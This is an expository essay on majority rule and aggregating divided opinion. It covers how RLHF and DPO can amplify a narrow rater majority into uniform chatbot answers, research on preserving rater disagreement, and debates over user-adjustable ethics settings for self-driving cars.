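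One reply is that elections already take some account of intensity, because voting takes effort and people with more at stake are more willing to make it. If the 49 people who stand to lose 2 units vote at twice the rate of the 51 who stand to gain 1, they will win. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* models large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes effort, and proves that in this model majority rule chooses the option with the greater total welfare and no supermajority rule does.

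This reply depends on people being free not to vote. It gives less support to following an opinion poll, where the pollster tries to hear from both sides in proportion to their numbers and answering takes little effort. It also doesn't help people who have a great deal at stake but can't vote, such as a patient who is unconscious in intensive care.

### A minority that always loses

Someone who loses one vote may win the next. If a group makes ten decisions by 51 votes to 49, and the sides form at random each time, each person will be on the winning side about five times on average. The chance of losing all ten is less than one in a thousand. But if the same 51 people vote together every time, the other 49 lose all ten. Each decision satisfies 51 people in both cases, so average satisfaction is the same, but its distribution is different.

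People who are regularly in the minority have much less reason to accept majority rule. Waldron quotes the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that Americans obeyed laws they disliked because a person in the minority today might be in the majority tomorrow. This reason is weaker when opinions on many questions follow party or religion, because the same people then keep losing. The Rae–Taylor result also applies less well here, since it assumes that everyone is equally likely to prefer either option.

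A single decision by an AI developer can create a permanent minority. If the hospital's system adopts the rule favoured by 51 percent, the other 49 percent lose every time the two rules would pick different patients, even though the public was surveyed only once. The developer could repeat the survey regularly, which would give the minority a chance to win people over. But with opinion this close, the rule might change back and forth because of sampling error.

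Defenders of majority rule can reply that any protection for the 49 percent takes something from the 51 percent, so more people lose when the minority wins a decision than when the majority does. This is a good reason not to let the minority decide everything, but it doesn't show that the majority should decide everything, since the hospital could apply each side's rule to some of the beds.

### Supermajorities and tiebreaks

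Some institutions require more than a bare majority. In Nebraska, at least five of the seven state supreme court judges must agree to strike down a law as unconstitutional, and in North Dakota four of five must. Waldron describes these rules as a presumption that laws are constitutional. They are deliberately not neutral, because a law stands unless enough judges oppose it. Criminal juries similarly start from a presumption of innocence.

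Requiring a supermajority means assuming that one mistake is worse than the other, such as convicting an innocent person rather than acquitting a guilty one. The size of the required majority should reflect how much worse it is, though not necessarily in proportion. A two-thirds rule requires one side to win at least twice as many votes as the other. In the model in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, where people choose whether to vote, this is equivalent to giving the other side's welfare four times as much weight.

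Other rules require a supermajority for either option and otherwise decide nothing. These treat both options alike but violate positive responsiveness, since a vote can move from 50–50 to 51–49 without changing the result. They work only if not deciding is possible and tolerable. Orentlicher (2020), in *Judicial Consensus*, goes further, arguing that the Supreme Court should decide its cases unanimously, as American juries do. A unanimity rule may encourage judges to look for a position that all can accept, but in a large population with firm views on both sides, it is unlikely to produce a decision.

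Committees often let the chair break exact ties with a casting vote, which favours a person and assumes that the chair has some special authority. In the British House of Commons, however, the Speaker by convention votes for further debate where possible and otherwise usually for the status quo, on the principle that a change should have a majority behind it. The Speaker's casting vote therefore mostly favours an option rather than a person.

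| Rule | Result at 51 for change, 49 against | Result at 50–50 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Change | Tie | A decision in every case |
| Majority, with a chair's casting vote | Change | The chair decides | Anonymity |
| Majority, with ties keeping the status quo | Change | Status quo | Neutrality |
| Majority, with ties broken by a coin | Change | Either, with equal chances | Predictability at a tie |
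| Two-thirds needed for change | Status quo | Status quo | Neutrality |
| Two-thirds needed for either option | No decision | No decision | Positive responsiveness |

Favouring the status quo makes sense if people have built their lives around it or if a change would be hard to undo. But the status quo may be unjust or accidental, and a new technology may not have one. For example, there is no established practice for how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and a pedestrian. The manufacturer would have to invent the default, and if the population were almost evenly split, a supermajority rule would keep that default in place.

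A developer can also adopt a supermajority rule without meaning to. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people and, to be cautious, keeps its current policy whenever the result is within the margin of error. A new policy then needs more than 53 percent support in the survey. Statistics alone can't justify that threshold, so the company should defend it as a choice about which mistake is worse.

### Whether a survey has the authority of an election

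Even if a bare majority of voters can legitimately decide a question, it doesn't follow that a bare majority of survey respondents can. An attempt to derive a car's ethics from people's choices illustrates the difference. In December 2025, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, by Gros, Kester and colleagues, reported an experiment with 89 people recruited on a Dutch university campus. Each participant saw 24 descriptions of accidents and, for each, chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The actions differed in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, whether the car broke the law, and damage to the environment.

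The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each factor mattered to the group. Their model first rules out the action in the more serious category of physical harm. If both actions fall in the same category, it adds up the weights of the other factors and the remaining differences in harm, and picks the action with the higher score. In severe accidents, an action's score fell by 1.89 if it harmed a blameless person instead of one who was fully responsible, and by 1.87 if the car seriously broke traffic law instead of fully obeying it. These penalties are almost equal, although individual participants may have thought that one was much worse than the other.

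Simplified versions of the model correctly predicted 63.8 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This figure measures how often the model predicted people's choices, not how often it was morally right. Its wrong predictions aren't necessarily failures, because a model that predicts the same answer for everyone can at best match the majority on each choice. If people split 51–49 on every choice, even a perfect model of the group would be right only 51 percent of the time. The participants disagreed considerably. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions.

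The participants also poorly represented the people such cars would affect. About 80 percent were between 18 and 24, and only 8 percent travelled mainly by private car. The six factors did not include whether the person at risk was a passenger or a pedestrian. Gros and colleagues present the study as a demonstration that their method can work. They acknowledge that it represents the typical preferences of their sample and does not settle whose preferences should guide a car.

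A larger and more representative sample would fix some of these problems. It could even reflect the public better than a vote with low turnout, such as Slovenia's referendum on assisted dying. But an election does more than measure opinion. Everyone eligible can take part, both sides can campaign, voters know their choice will have consequences, and they can usually reverse it later. When someone chooses between two imaginary accidents for a researcher, neither they nor the people affected have agreed that the choice should become a rule.

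Waldron's doubts about judges apply here too. He finds it much harder to explain why nine judges should have equal votes over a whole country than why its citizens should, and his best answer is that elected politicians appointed the judges. Survey respondents and paid raters don't have even this indirect connection to the public. Close decisions by small panels can also depend on who happens to be on the panel. Waldron cites *Lochner v. New York*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in 1905. Of the 22 judges who considered the case at any stage, 12 thought the law was constitutional, but five of the ten who disagreed formed the majority on the Supreme Court.

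Gros and colleagues plan to show people the model's decisions and the reasons for them, then revise the model in response. Participants could then object to the rule itself, which the original experiment didn't let them do, but they still couldn't remove the people who set it.

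## What does training on human ratings do with a 51–49 split?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model on human ratings, can turn a small majority into nearly uniform behaviour, so a developer may end up with majority rule without choosing it. Suppose a chatbot can reply either that assisted dying should be legal or that it should not, the two replies are equally well written, and 51 percent of raters prefer the reply in favour. After RLHF, the chatbot might argue for legalisation in about half of its replies or in nearly all of them, depending on settings that the developer probably chose for other reasons.

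### From ratings to a reward gap

The comparisons first go to the reward model. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It connects the share of people who prefer one answer to the difference between the two answers' scores. If *d* is the score of the reply in favour minus the score of the reply against, then

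share who prefer the reply in favour = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

where *e* is about 2.718. Equal scores correspond to a 50–50 split, a gap of 1 to about 73–27, and a gap of 3 to about 95–5. Solving for *d* gives the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 51–49 split implies a gap of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04.

Other influences on the raters can easily outweigh a gap this small. Zhang and colleagues found that the length of an answer contributed to many disagreements between raters. If people preferred the longer of two otherwise equal replies 52 percent of the time, length would add 0.08 to the longer reply's reward, twice what the 51–49 majority adds to the reply it prefers. A reward model could then favour the reply against legalisation simply because it was longer.

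The gap is 0.04 only if the reward model learns from every rating instead of from majority labels. If a developer asks 1,001 people about one pair of replies and trains on only the majority's choice, the training data look unanimous. No finite gap fits unanimous data exactly, so training keeps widening the gap until something stops it. Small panels exaggerate the majority much less. If panels of three rate many pairs like this one, about 51.5 percent of the majority labels will favour legalisation, which implies a gap of 0.06.

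### From the reward gap to the model's answers

The next stage adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward. Suppose the reply in favour of legalisation scores 0.04 and the reply against scores 0. If the model argues in favour with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.04*q*. A model that matches the raters by arguing in favour 51 percent of the time earns 0.0204, while one that always argues in favour earns 0.04. The same holds for any gap above zero, so maximising reward alone leads the model to give the 51 percent's answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same 51–49 example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and prove the general result, which they call almost trivial.

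Developers seldom maximise reward alone, because the reward model makes mistakes and a language model can learn to exploit them. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a number called beta (β) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the starting model gives the reply in favour with probability *s*, training maximises

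0.04*q* − β × [*q* ln(*q*/*s*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*))]

The expression in square brackets is zero when *q* equals *s* and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of *q*:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × (0.51/0.49)^(1/β)

The trained model's odds are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model gives both replies equally often, so its odds are 1. With a β of 1, the trained model argues for legalisation 51 percent of the time, matching the raters. With a β of 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.04 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 1.5, and the share rises to 60 percent. With a β of 0.01, they are raised to the hundredth power, which gives about 55, and the share rises to 98 percent.

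Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). (Some papers use β for the inverse, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty.) Even at 0.1, the top of this range, an 80–20 majority among raters becomes nearly unanimous in the model, at 99.9999 percent. The same formula applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

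A small β also magnifies sampling error. At β = 0.01, the model argues for legalisation 98 percent of the time if 51 percent of the raters favour it, but only 2 percent of the time if 49 percent do. Even a random sample of 1,000 people can easily put the minority view ahead, so chance differences in who is sampled could reverse what the chatbot tells nearly everyone.

Setting β to 1 would avoid this, but the same penalty normally applies to every question in training. Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer an accurate reply about a drug dose to an inaccurate one, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. With a β of 1, the trained model would still give the inaccurate reply 10 percent of the time. With a β of 0.1, it would do so less than once in three billion replies. A developer has good reason to want the lower β for questions of fact, but the raters' choices alone don't show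 which questions are about facts and which are about values.

These percentages assume that the model can represent any mix of replies and that training finds the best one, but developers often stop training before that point. The reward model's gaps are also estimates. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to overfit their training data and that β may partly correct for this, in which case β distorts the final mix less than the formula implies.

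### A starting model that already leans one way

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about assisted dying before anyone rates its replies, so it is unlikely to start out balanced. Because the formula multiplies the model's starting odds by a factor that depends on the raters, any initial lean carries over into the trained model. The table applies the formula to several starting models, assuming that 51 percent of raters always prefer the reply in favour.

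| How often the starting model argues for legalisation | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 40% | 41% | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 36% |

With a β of 1, a model that starts out giving the majority's answer 10 percent of the time hardly moves, although just over half of the raters disagree with most of its replies. With a β of 0.01, training reverses that lean and pushes the model past 51 percent. A β of about 0.018 would bring this model to 51 percent, but it would take a model that starts at 50 percent to 90 percent, so a single β can't correct for different starting points on different questions.

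To measure how lopsided starting models are, Xiao and colleagues had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of replies to the same prompts, then compared the probabilities of the two replies in each pair. One reply was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were usually more moderate. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

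This measurement compares exact wordings, and a model can express the same opinion in many ways. The exact wording of a long argument for legalisation may be very improbable even if half of what the model writes on the subject is in favour. The experiment is good evidence that starting models are unbalanced between particular texts, but much weaker evidence of how unbalanced they are between moral positions.

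### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. Their main example is a starting model that almost never gives one of the two replies. If that reply's probability is zero, multiplying its odds by any factor leaves it at zero, whatever the raters want, so the view that disappears could even be the majority's.

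Later work uses the term more broadly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, applies it to training without any penalty, where the highest-scoring reply takes all the probability. Adding a penalty prevents this collapse, but the usual penalty also passes on the starting model's lean, so the two versions need different remedies.

The correction that Xiao and colleagues propose, *preference matching*, replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. In the two-reply case, training maximises

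0.04*q* − *q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

The sum of the two logarithmic terms is largest when the model gives both replies equally often. The whole expression is largest when ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) equals 0.04, so *q* is 51 percent. The starting model no longer appears in the formula, so its lean doesn't affect the ideal result. The replies match the raters' split, as distributional pluralism requires.

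In practice, staying close to the starting model also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues applied the correction directly to OPT-1.3B, its perplexity, which is lower for fluent text, was about 2,340, compared with about 7 after standard training. Llama-2-7B answered one prompt by repeating "thank" over and over. The researchers therefore limited the correction to replies that had a reasonably high probability under the starting model and kept a penalty for the rest.

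They then measured how far each model's relative probabilities for pairs of replies were from the reward model's preferences, with zero as a perfect match. The modified method reduced this distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, or about 29 percent, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, or about 41 percent. The Llama result used a β of 1. With a β of 0.1, the method reduced Llama's distance by about 13 percent at best, from 1.53 to 1.33. The method also made replies less fluent, and Llama's replies became more than twice as long in the version with the 29 percent improvement.

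Even the improved models were far from a perfect match, and the target was the reward model, not the raters. If a reward model has learned that people like long replies, preference matching will reproduce that preference too. Xiao and colleagues want the method used only for prompts with no single correct answer, so someone has to decide which prompts those are.

Slocum and colleagues take a similar approach but keep some influence from the starting model. The usual penalty rewards variety and also favours text that the starting model was likely to produce, and β controls the strength of both effects. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, sets the two strengths separately. With a weight of 1 on variety and 0.1 on the pull towards the starting model, a model that argued for legalisation 10 percent of the time before training would do so about 46 percent of the time afterwards. The standard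 method with a β of 0.1 would leave it at 14 percent.

In the researchers' tests on a model with seven billion parameters, the best setting lay between standard training and full proportionality, because quality fell as the bonus for variety grew. Noise in the ratings may partly explain this drop. Raters disagreed on about 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. Matching the raters' split preserves these errors, which exaggerating the majority helps to remove.

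*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes a more recent method, in which the developer specifies how often each view should appear and a second language model judges which view each reply expresses. In the paper's experiments, this brought the model's replies on one value question closer to the chosen mix while raising its reward on another. A developer could therefore base the proportions on a good opinion poll instead of the raters' split. Other researchers would replace the reward score itself, for instance with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose between answers by chance.

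### Whether it helps to keep the raters' disagreement

All of these corrections work only if the training data still records the split. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested several ways of handling disagreement before training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Each reply had about three raters on average, and their scores on the five-point scale differed in 85 percent of cases.

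The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with DPO, preparing the data in five ways. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Used the most common rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
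| Used one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only replies with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should not treat it as noise.

The result for averaging complicates this conclusion. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't record disagreement (ratings of 1 and 5 give the same average as two ratings of 3). It also leaves one label per reply, as majority voting does, so a larger number of labels probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Unlike majority voting, though, averaging takes account of how strongly the outvoted rater felt. Three people choosing among five scores will often give three different ones, and the "majority" label is then one person's rating picked at random. That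 may be why majority voting did little better than using a single rater. The unanimous set was also at a disadvantage because it was small. Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the 1,761 replies, so it can have contained only about 260.

The choice of raters also mattered. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. So although keeping every rating preserves the disagreement within a panel, it can't correct for a panel that over-represents one group.

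The experiment measured success as a fall in toxicity, a goal the researchers had set in advance. No comparable measure exists for a chatbot discussing assisted dying, because only about half the population would see a shift in either direction as an improvement. The researchers also did not test whether the trained models represented outvoted raters more faithfully.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a study of hate speech, found less benefit from keeping disagreement. It concerns models that classify posts instead of writing replies. Three people had labelled each of 20,148 posts in the HateXplain dataset as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed about 950 of the test posts, and in 42.6 percent of those cases they differed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

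The researchers trained one classifier on the majority labels and another on the share of raters who chose each label. A third predicted each rater's label separately and averaged the predictions. The majority-label classifier was right on about 80 percent of posts with unanimous labels and 58 percent of disputed ones. Training on the shares barely changed these figures, while modelling individual raters widened the gap to 83 and 55 percent. But modelling individuals also lowered the classifier's confidence when it was wrong. On its mistakes about posts that were either hateful or offensive, its average confidence was just under 50 percent, compared with 71 percent for the majority-label classifier.

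The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because a disputed post has no agreed label for a classifier to get right. The difference in confidence is more informative. A moderation system that is unsure about a disputed post can send it to a person, but one that has learned to treat a 2–1 vote as settled won't signal that the post needs review.

The raters had also marked the words that justified their labels. In 58 percent of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, both raters had marked more than half of the words that either had marked. This suggests that many of these raters read the post the same way but had different thresholds for the labels. Without information about the raters' backgrounds, the study can't show whether those thresholds reflect lasting differences in values or personal quirks. It used one dataset and one older type of language model,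 BERT, and presents the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

Together, the two experiments show that the way developers process disagreement can affect a model's behaviour and confidence, but neither involved a population evenly divided on a moral question. The figures for a 51–49 split come from the mathematics of the training objective, not from measurements in a chatbot.

### When a product needs one answer

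This kind of training is largely meant to make a model's behaviour narrower. Dierking and colleagues describe the aim as making desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets opposite advice may reasonably conclude that it is broken. A hospital may want its system to rank two identical groups of patients in the same way, and engineers can test a car more easily if it always does the same thing in the same situation. From this point of view, a model that gives the 51 percent's answer 98 percent of the time is close to what the developer wanted.

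This is a good reason to give one answer, but a weak reason to let a reward gap of 0.04 determine which. A company that wants its chatbot to take a position on assisted dying can choose one deliberately and publish its reasons. If it leaves the choice to training, the chatbot's answers will be just as consistent, but the position may depend on who happened to rate the replies or which reply was longer.

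The highest-scoring reply also need not take a side. When there are more than two replies, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by how often each is preferred, on average, to the others. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions this ranking is the same as the Borda count, a voting rule that tends to favour compromises. Suppose raters also see a reply that explains both positions on assisted dying. Everyone prefers it to the reply they disagree with, and one person in ten on each side also prefers it to the reply they agree with. It then beats the reply in favour by 54 to 46 and the reply against by 56 to 44, so it gets the highest score even though 90 percent of people would rather see their own view. Critics of the Borda count object that it can reward blandness in this way. Adding several near-copies of one reply can also change the result, because the scores depend on which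 replies are compared.

A consistent default does less harm if users can override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. To test whether training preserves this flexibility, they trained three language models towards one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual freedom against loyalty to a group. In most runs, every training example favoured the same side, so the training was much more one-sided than a 51–49 split among raters would be. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new multiple-choice questions, and with further training they increasingly failed to answer from the other side even when explicitly instructed to.

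In most of these failures, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, they identified the matching answer but refused to give it. Further training only on matching answers to views restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer who wants a single default may therefore be able to keep it and still let users ask for the other side.

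## How would a user-adjustable ethics setting work?

Several writers have proposed user control for self-driving cars too, through a personal ethics setting that would let each user choose the moral rule their car follows when it can't avoid an accident. Under a mandatory ethics setting, every car would follow the same rule. User choice is appealing when the public is evenly divided. The organisers of a Stanford University workshop asked whether a lack of clear consensus on values would permit, or even oblige, makers to give operators the choice.

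*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a knob that lets users choose between three ethical modes for a self-driving car. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, every life counts equally and the car minimises the number of deaths. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers at other people's expense. Users could change the mode between journeys, for example when they have a child on board.

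Users would have to choose a setting before anything goes wrong, because a typical accident allows only one or two seconds to react. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) cites simulator experiments suggesting that people who have been reading or napping can need up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road.

### Three modes and three accidents

Contissa and colleagues apply the knob to three scenarios from earlier research on self-driving cars, in which every outcome is certain.

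| What the car can do | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill one passer-by | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| (b) Stay on course and kill one pedestrian, or swerve and kill its passenger | Swerves | Needs a tiebreak | Stays on course |
| (c) Stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger | Swerves | Swerves | Stays on course |

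The mode makes no difference in scenario (a), because the passenger is safe either way. Contissa and colleagues think the car should then minimise deaths. A human driver who stayed on course could argue that letting several people die is less bad than killing one. The researchers say this excuse doesn't apply to a car, because someone chose its behaviour in advance, so staying on course is as deliberate as swerving. But Lin thinks it is reasonable to believe that killing is worse than letting die, and a user who believes this can't express it with the knob.

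Scenario (b), which divides the population in the running example, is also the one where impartial mode gives no answer. Contissa and colleagues suggest a presumption in favour of either passengers or third parties, or a random choice. In this scenario, a presumption for passengers makes impartial mode act the same as egoistic mode, and one for third parties makes it act the same as altruistic mode. If the manufacturer picks either presumption, it decides the disputed question for everyone who chose impartial mode.

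In scenario (c), only the egoistic car stays on course. Someone who would save the passenger over one pedestrian but not over five has no suitable mode, unless the manufacturer breaks ties in the passenger's favour.

### Weighing lives by probability

In a real accident, the car could only estimate who is likely to die. Contissa and colleagues therefore also describe a knob that turns continuously from 0 to 1. Its position, *x*, is the weight of the passenger's life, and a third party's life has the weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by a probability of death:

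weighted risk of swerving = *x* × chance that swerving kills the passenger

weighted risk of going straight = (1 − *x*) × chance that going straight kills the third party

The car then takes the action with the lower weighted risk. Suppose a passenger sets the knob to 0.6, which makes their life count 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk falls to 0.7, the weighted risk of going straight falls to 0.28, and the car goes straight. An impartial car, with the knob at 0.5, would still swerve, because its weighted risks would be 0.25 for swerving and 0.35 for going straight.

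In general, the car swerves if the pedestrian's risk divided by the passenger's risk is greater than *x*/(1 − *x*). The pedestrian's risk is 1.8 times the passenger's in the first example and 1.4 times in the second. The passenger's weight of 1.5 lies between the two, so the car swerves only in the first example.

Exact ties are now rare, since they require the two weighted risks to be equal. But an impartial car would base its choice on the difference between a 51 percent risk to one person and a 50 percent risk to the other, even if its estimates could be off by much more than one percentage point.

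The scale on the knob can also mislead. The table shows what different positions mean when going straight would certainly kill a pedestrian.

| Knob position | Weight of the passenger's life compared with a stranger's | The car kills the pedestrian if swerving is riskier for the passenger than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | equal | never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 times | 33% |
| 0.95 | 19 times | 5.3% |
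| 0.99 | 99 times | 1.0% |

Raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.6 has a moderate effect, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the car give about five times as much weight to its passenger's risk relative to a pedestrian's. At 1, the car would kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger even the smallest risk of death. At 0, it would accept its passenger's certain death to spare a pedestrian a one-in-a-thousand risk. Most people who call themselves egoists or altruists probably don't mean anything so extreme.

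When more people are at risk, the car multiplies each result by the number of people. With the knob at 0.6 and the original risks of 0.5 and 0.9, four passengers and two pedestrians give 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 for swerving and 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 for going straight, so the car now goes straight. An impartial car would do the same, because swerving would kill two people on average and going straight would kill 1.8.

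The same approach can handle an example from Lin in which one option endangers everyone. A car meets a school bus on a cliff road. It can drive off the cliff, which would certainly kill its one occupant, or hit the bus, which would give each of the 30 people in the two vehicles a one-in-three chance of dying. Hitting the bus would kill ten people on average, so an impartial car drives off the cliff. A car that adds up the weighted risks to everyone hits the bus only if its occupant's life counts more than 14.5 times as much as a stranger's, which corresponds to a knob position of about 0.94.

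People who agree that all lives count equally can still disagree about how to combine risks. Suppose going straight has a 90 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60 percent chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because 0.9 is less than 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, that protects whoever would be worst off. A car following that rule swerves, so that nobody faces a risk above 60 percent. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be would have a 45 percent chance of dying if the car swerved, but only 22.5 percent if it went straight. The knob's designer has to choose one of these rules to define what "impartial" means.

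### Why the user should choose

The philosopher Jason Millar made an influential moral case for user choice in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks this problem has no right answer that a designer could apply to everyone. For the passenger, it is in effect an end-of-life decision, and medicine normally leaves such decisions to the patient. Doctors don't force chemotherapy on a patient who refuses it, even if they think the refusal is a mistake.

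In *Technology as moral proxy*, Millar (2014) writes that when a machine answers a moral question that arises in its use, it acts as a proxy for a person. His dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, compares these machines to people who make medical decisions for patients who can't. A medical proxy should not simply follow their own values, and Millar thinks designers shouldn't impose theirs on drivers either. He calls imposing them "paternalism by design". As with medical consent, he thinks the designer should consult the user only when the moral stakes for that person are high enough.

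Lin makes a related point about consent. A person might willingly drive off the cliff to save the children on the bus, but that is different from a machine making the sacrifice for them when they never knew it was possible. Users would at least learn of this possibility from a setting, but they would also learn of it from a clear warning about a mandatory rule, so the point supports disclosure more than choice.

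In *Crashing into the Unknown*, the lawyer Jeffrey Gurney (2016) points out a serious weakness in the comparison with medicine. A patient who refuses treatment does not deprive other patients of it, whereas a car owner who chooses strict self-preservation may cause the death of a baby in a carriage. Gurney adds that people already leave such decisions to others when they board a bus or a plane, since drivers and pilots don't ask passengers how to handle an emergency.

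Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that Millar's argument assumes the choice belongs to the driver, since imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully theirs. In the tunnel problem, the child's life is at stake as well as the driver's, so an advocate of user choice has to explain why the decision belongs to the driver before calling a mandatory setting paternalistic.

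Thoma offers a better argument, which applies to a divided public. When reasonable people disagree about a moral question, a government or company should arguably avoid imposing one side's view. One way to do this is to divide moral decisions into areas and let each person decide within their own, as a setting in every car would. But the areas still need boundaries, and people disagree about those too. Gurney reports a poll about the tunnel problem in which 44 percent thought the person in the car should decide, 33 percent the government and 12 percent the manufacturer.

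### The defence of necessity

Contissa and colleagues also make a legal case for the knob. It rests on necessity, a defence for people who do something normally criminal to escape a grave danger. Its definition varies between countries, but it commonly requires a present danger of serious bodily harm that the person did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and a proportionate response. The researchers think that a human driver who stays on course to save their own life could use this defence in scenarios (b) and (c), even if several pedestrians die.

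A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in a weaker position, because the programmer's own life isn't in danger. Legal systems differ on whether someone who harms one person to save another can rely on necessity. Where they can't, programming the car either way in scenario (b) may be unlawful, because the programmer would be arbitrarily choosing between two lives. In scenario (c), Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would accept a program that kills several people to save one.

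The knob gives the choice back to someone whose life is at stake. The researchers argue that a user who selects egoistic mode has anticipated a danger to themselves, so the defence may apply to them as it does to a driver. If it does, they would avoid criminal punishment but might still have to compensate the victims. A related paper, *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, goes further and argues that only the user should make the choice.

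This argument depends on treating a decision made in advance like one made in an emergency. Lin observes that drivers who react badly in a split second are unlikely to be prosecuted, because they act without forethought or malice, whereas programmers have plenty of time to think. But a user who sets a knob at home also has time to think, and isn't in any present danger. In scenario (a), Contissa and colleagues say that choosing in advance removes the excuse that the car merely let people die. They don't fully explain why it should remove that excuse but leave the defence of necessity intact.

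Lin suggests that the occupants of a self-driving car should arguably bear more of the risk, or all of it, because they brought the machine onto public roads. A court that agreed might be reluctant to accept that the occupants had done nothing to create the danger.

### Who pays when someone is hurt

The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners* presents user settings mainly as a way to move liability from the company to the customer. Fortune (2019) reported a broader proposal by Omoju Miller, a machine learning engineer at the software company GitHub, for "morality" modes that would also cover everyday driving. Someone who enjoys speeding and cutting off other drivers could choose an aggressive mode, but would be liable if the car hit another vehicle.

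Gurney expects a setting to protect manufacturers from only some claims. If an owner chose self-sacrifice and died in a tunnel accident, their family could hardly argue that the car was defective for doing what the owner asked. But if an owner told the car to hit a school bus rather than drive off a bridge, the children's families could argue that the manufacturer should never have offered that option. They would also have a reason to sue the company, since few owners could afford to compensate them all. Owners might not welcome the choice, because they could no longer blame the manufacturer for it.

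Lin makes this objection in a 2014 *Wired* article whose title calls adjustable ethics settings "a terrible idea". As Gurney recounts, Lin asks readers to imagine settings that would save rich people over poor people, men over women, or Christians over Muslims. Almost everyone would want the manufacturer to leave those out. But a company that excludes some options has decided that the others are acceptable, so it remains responsible for what it offers.

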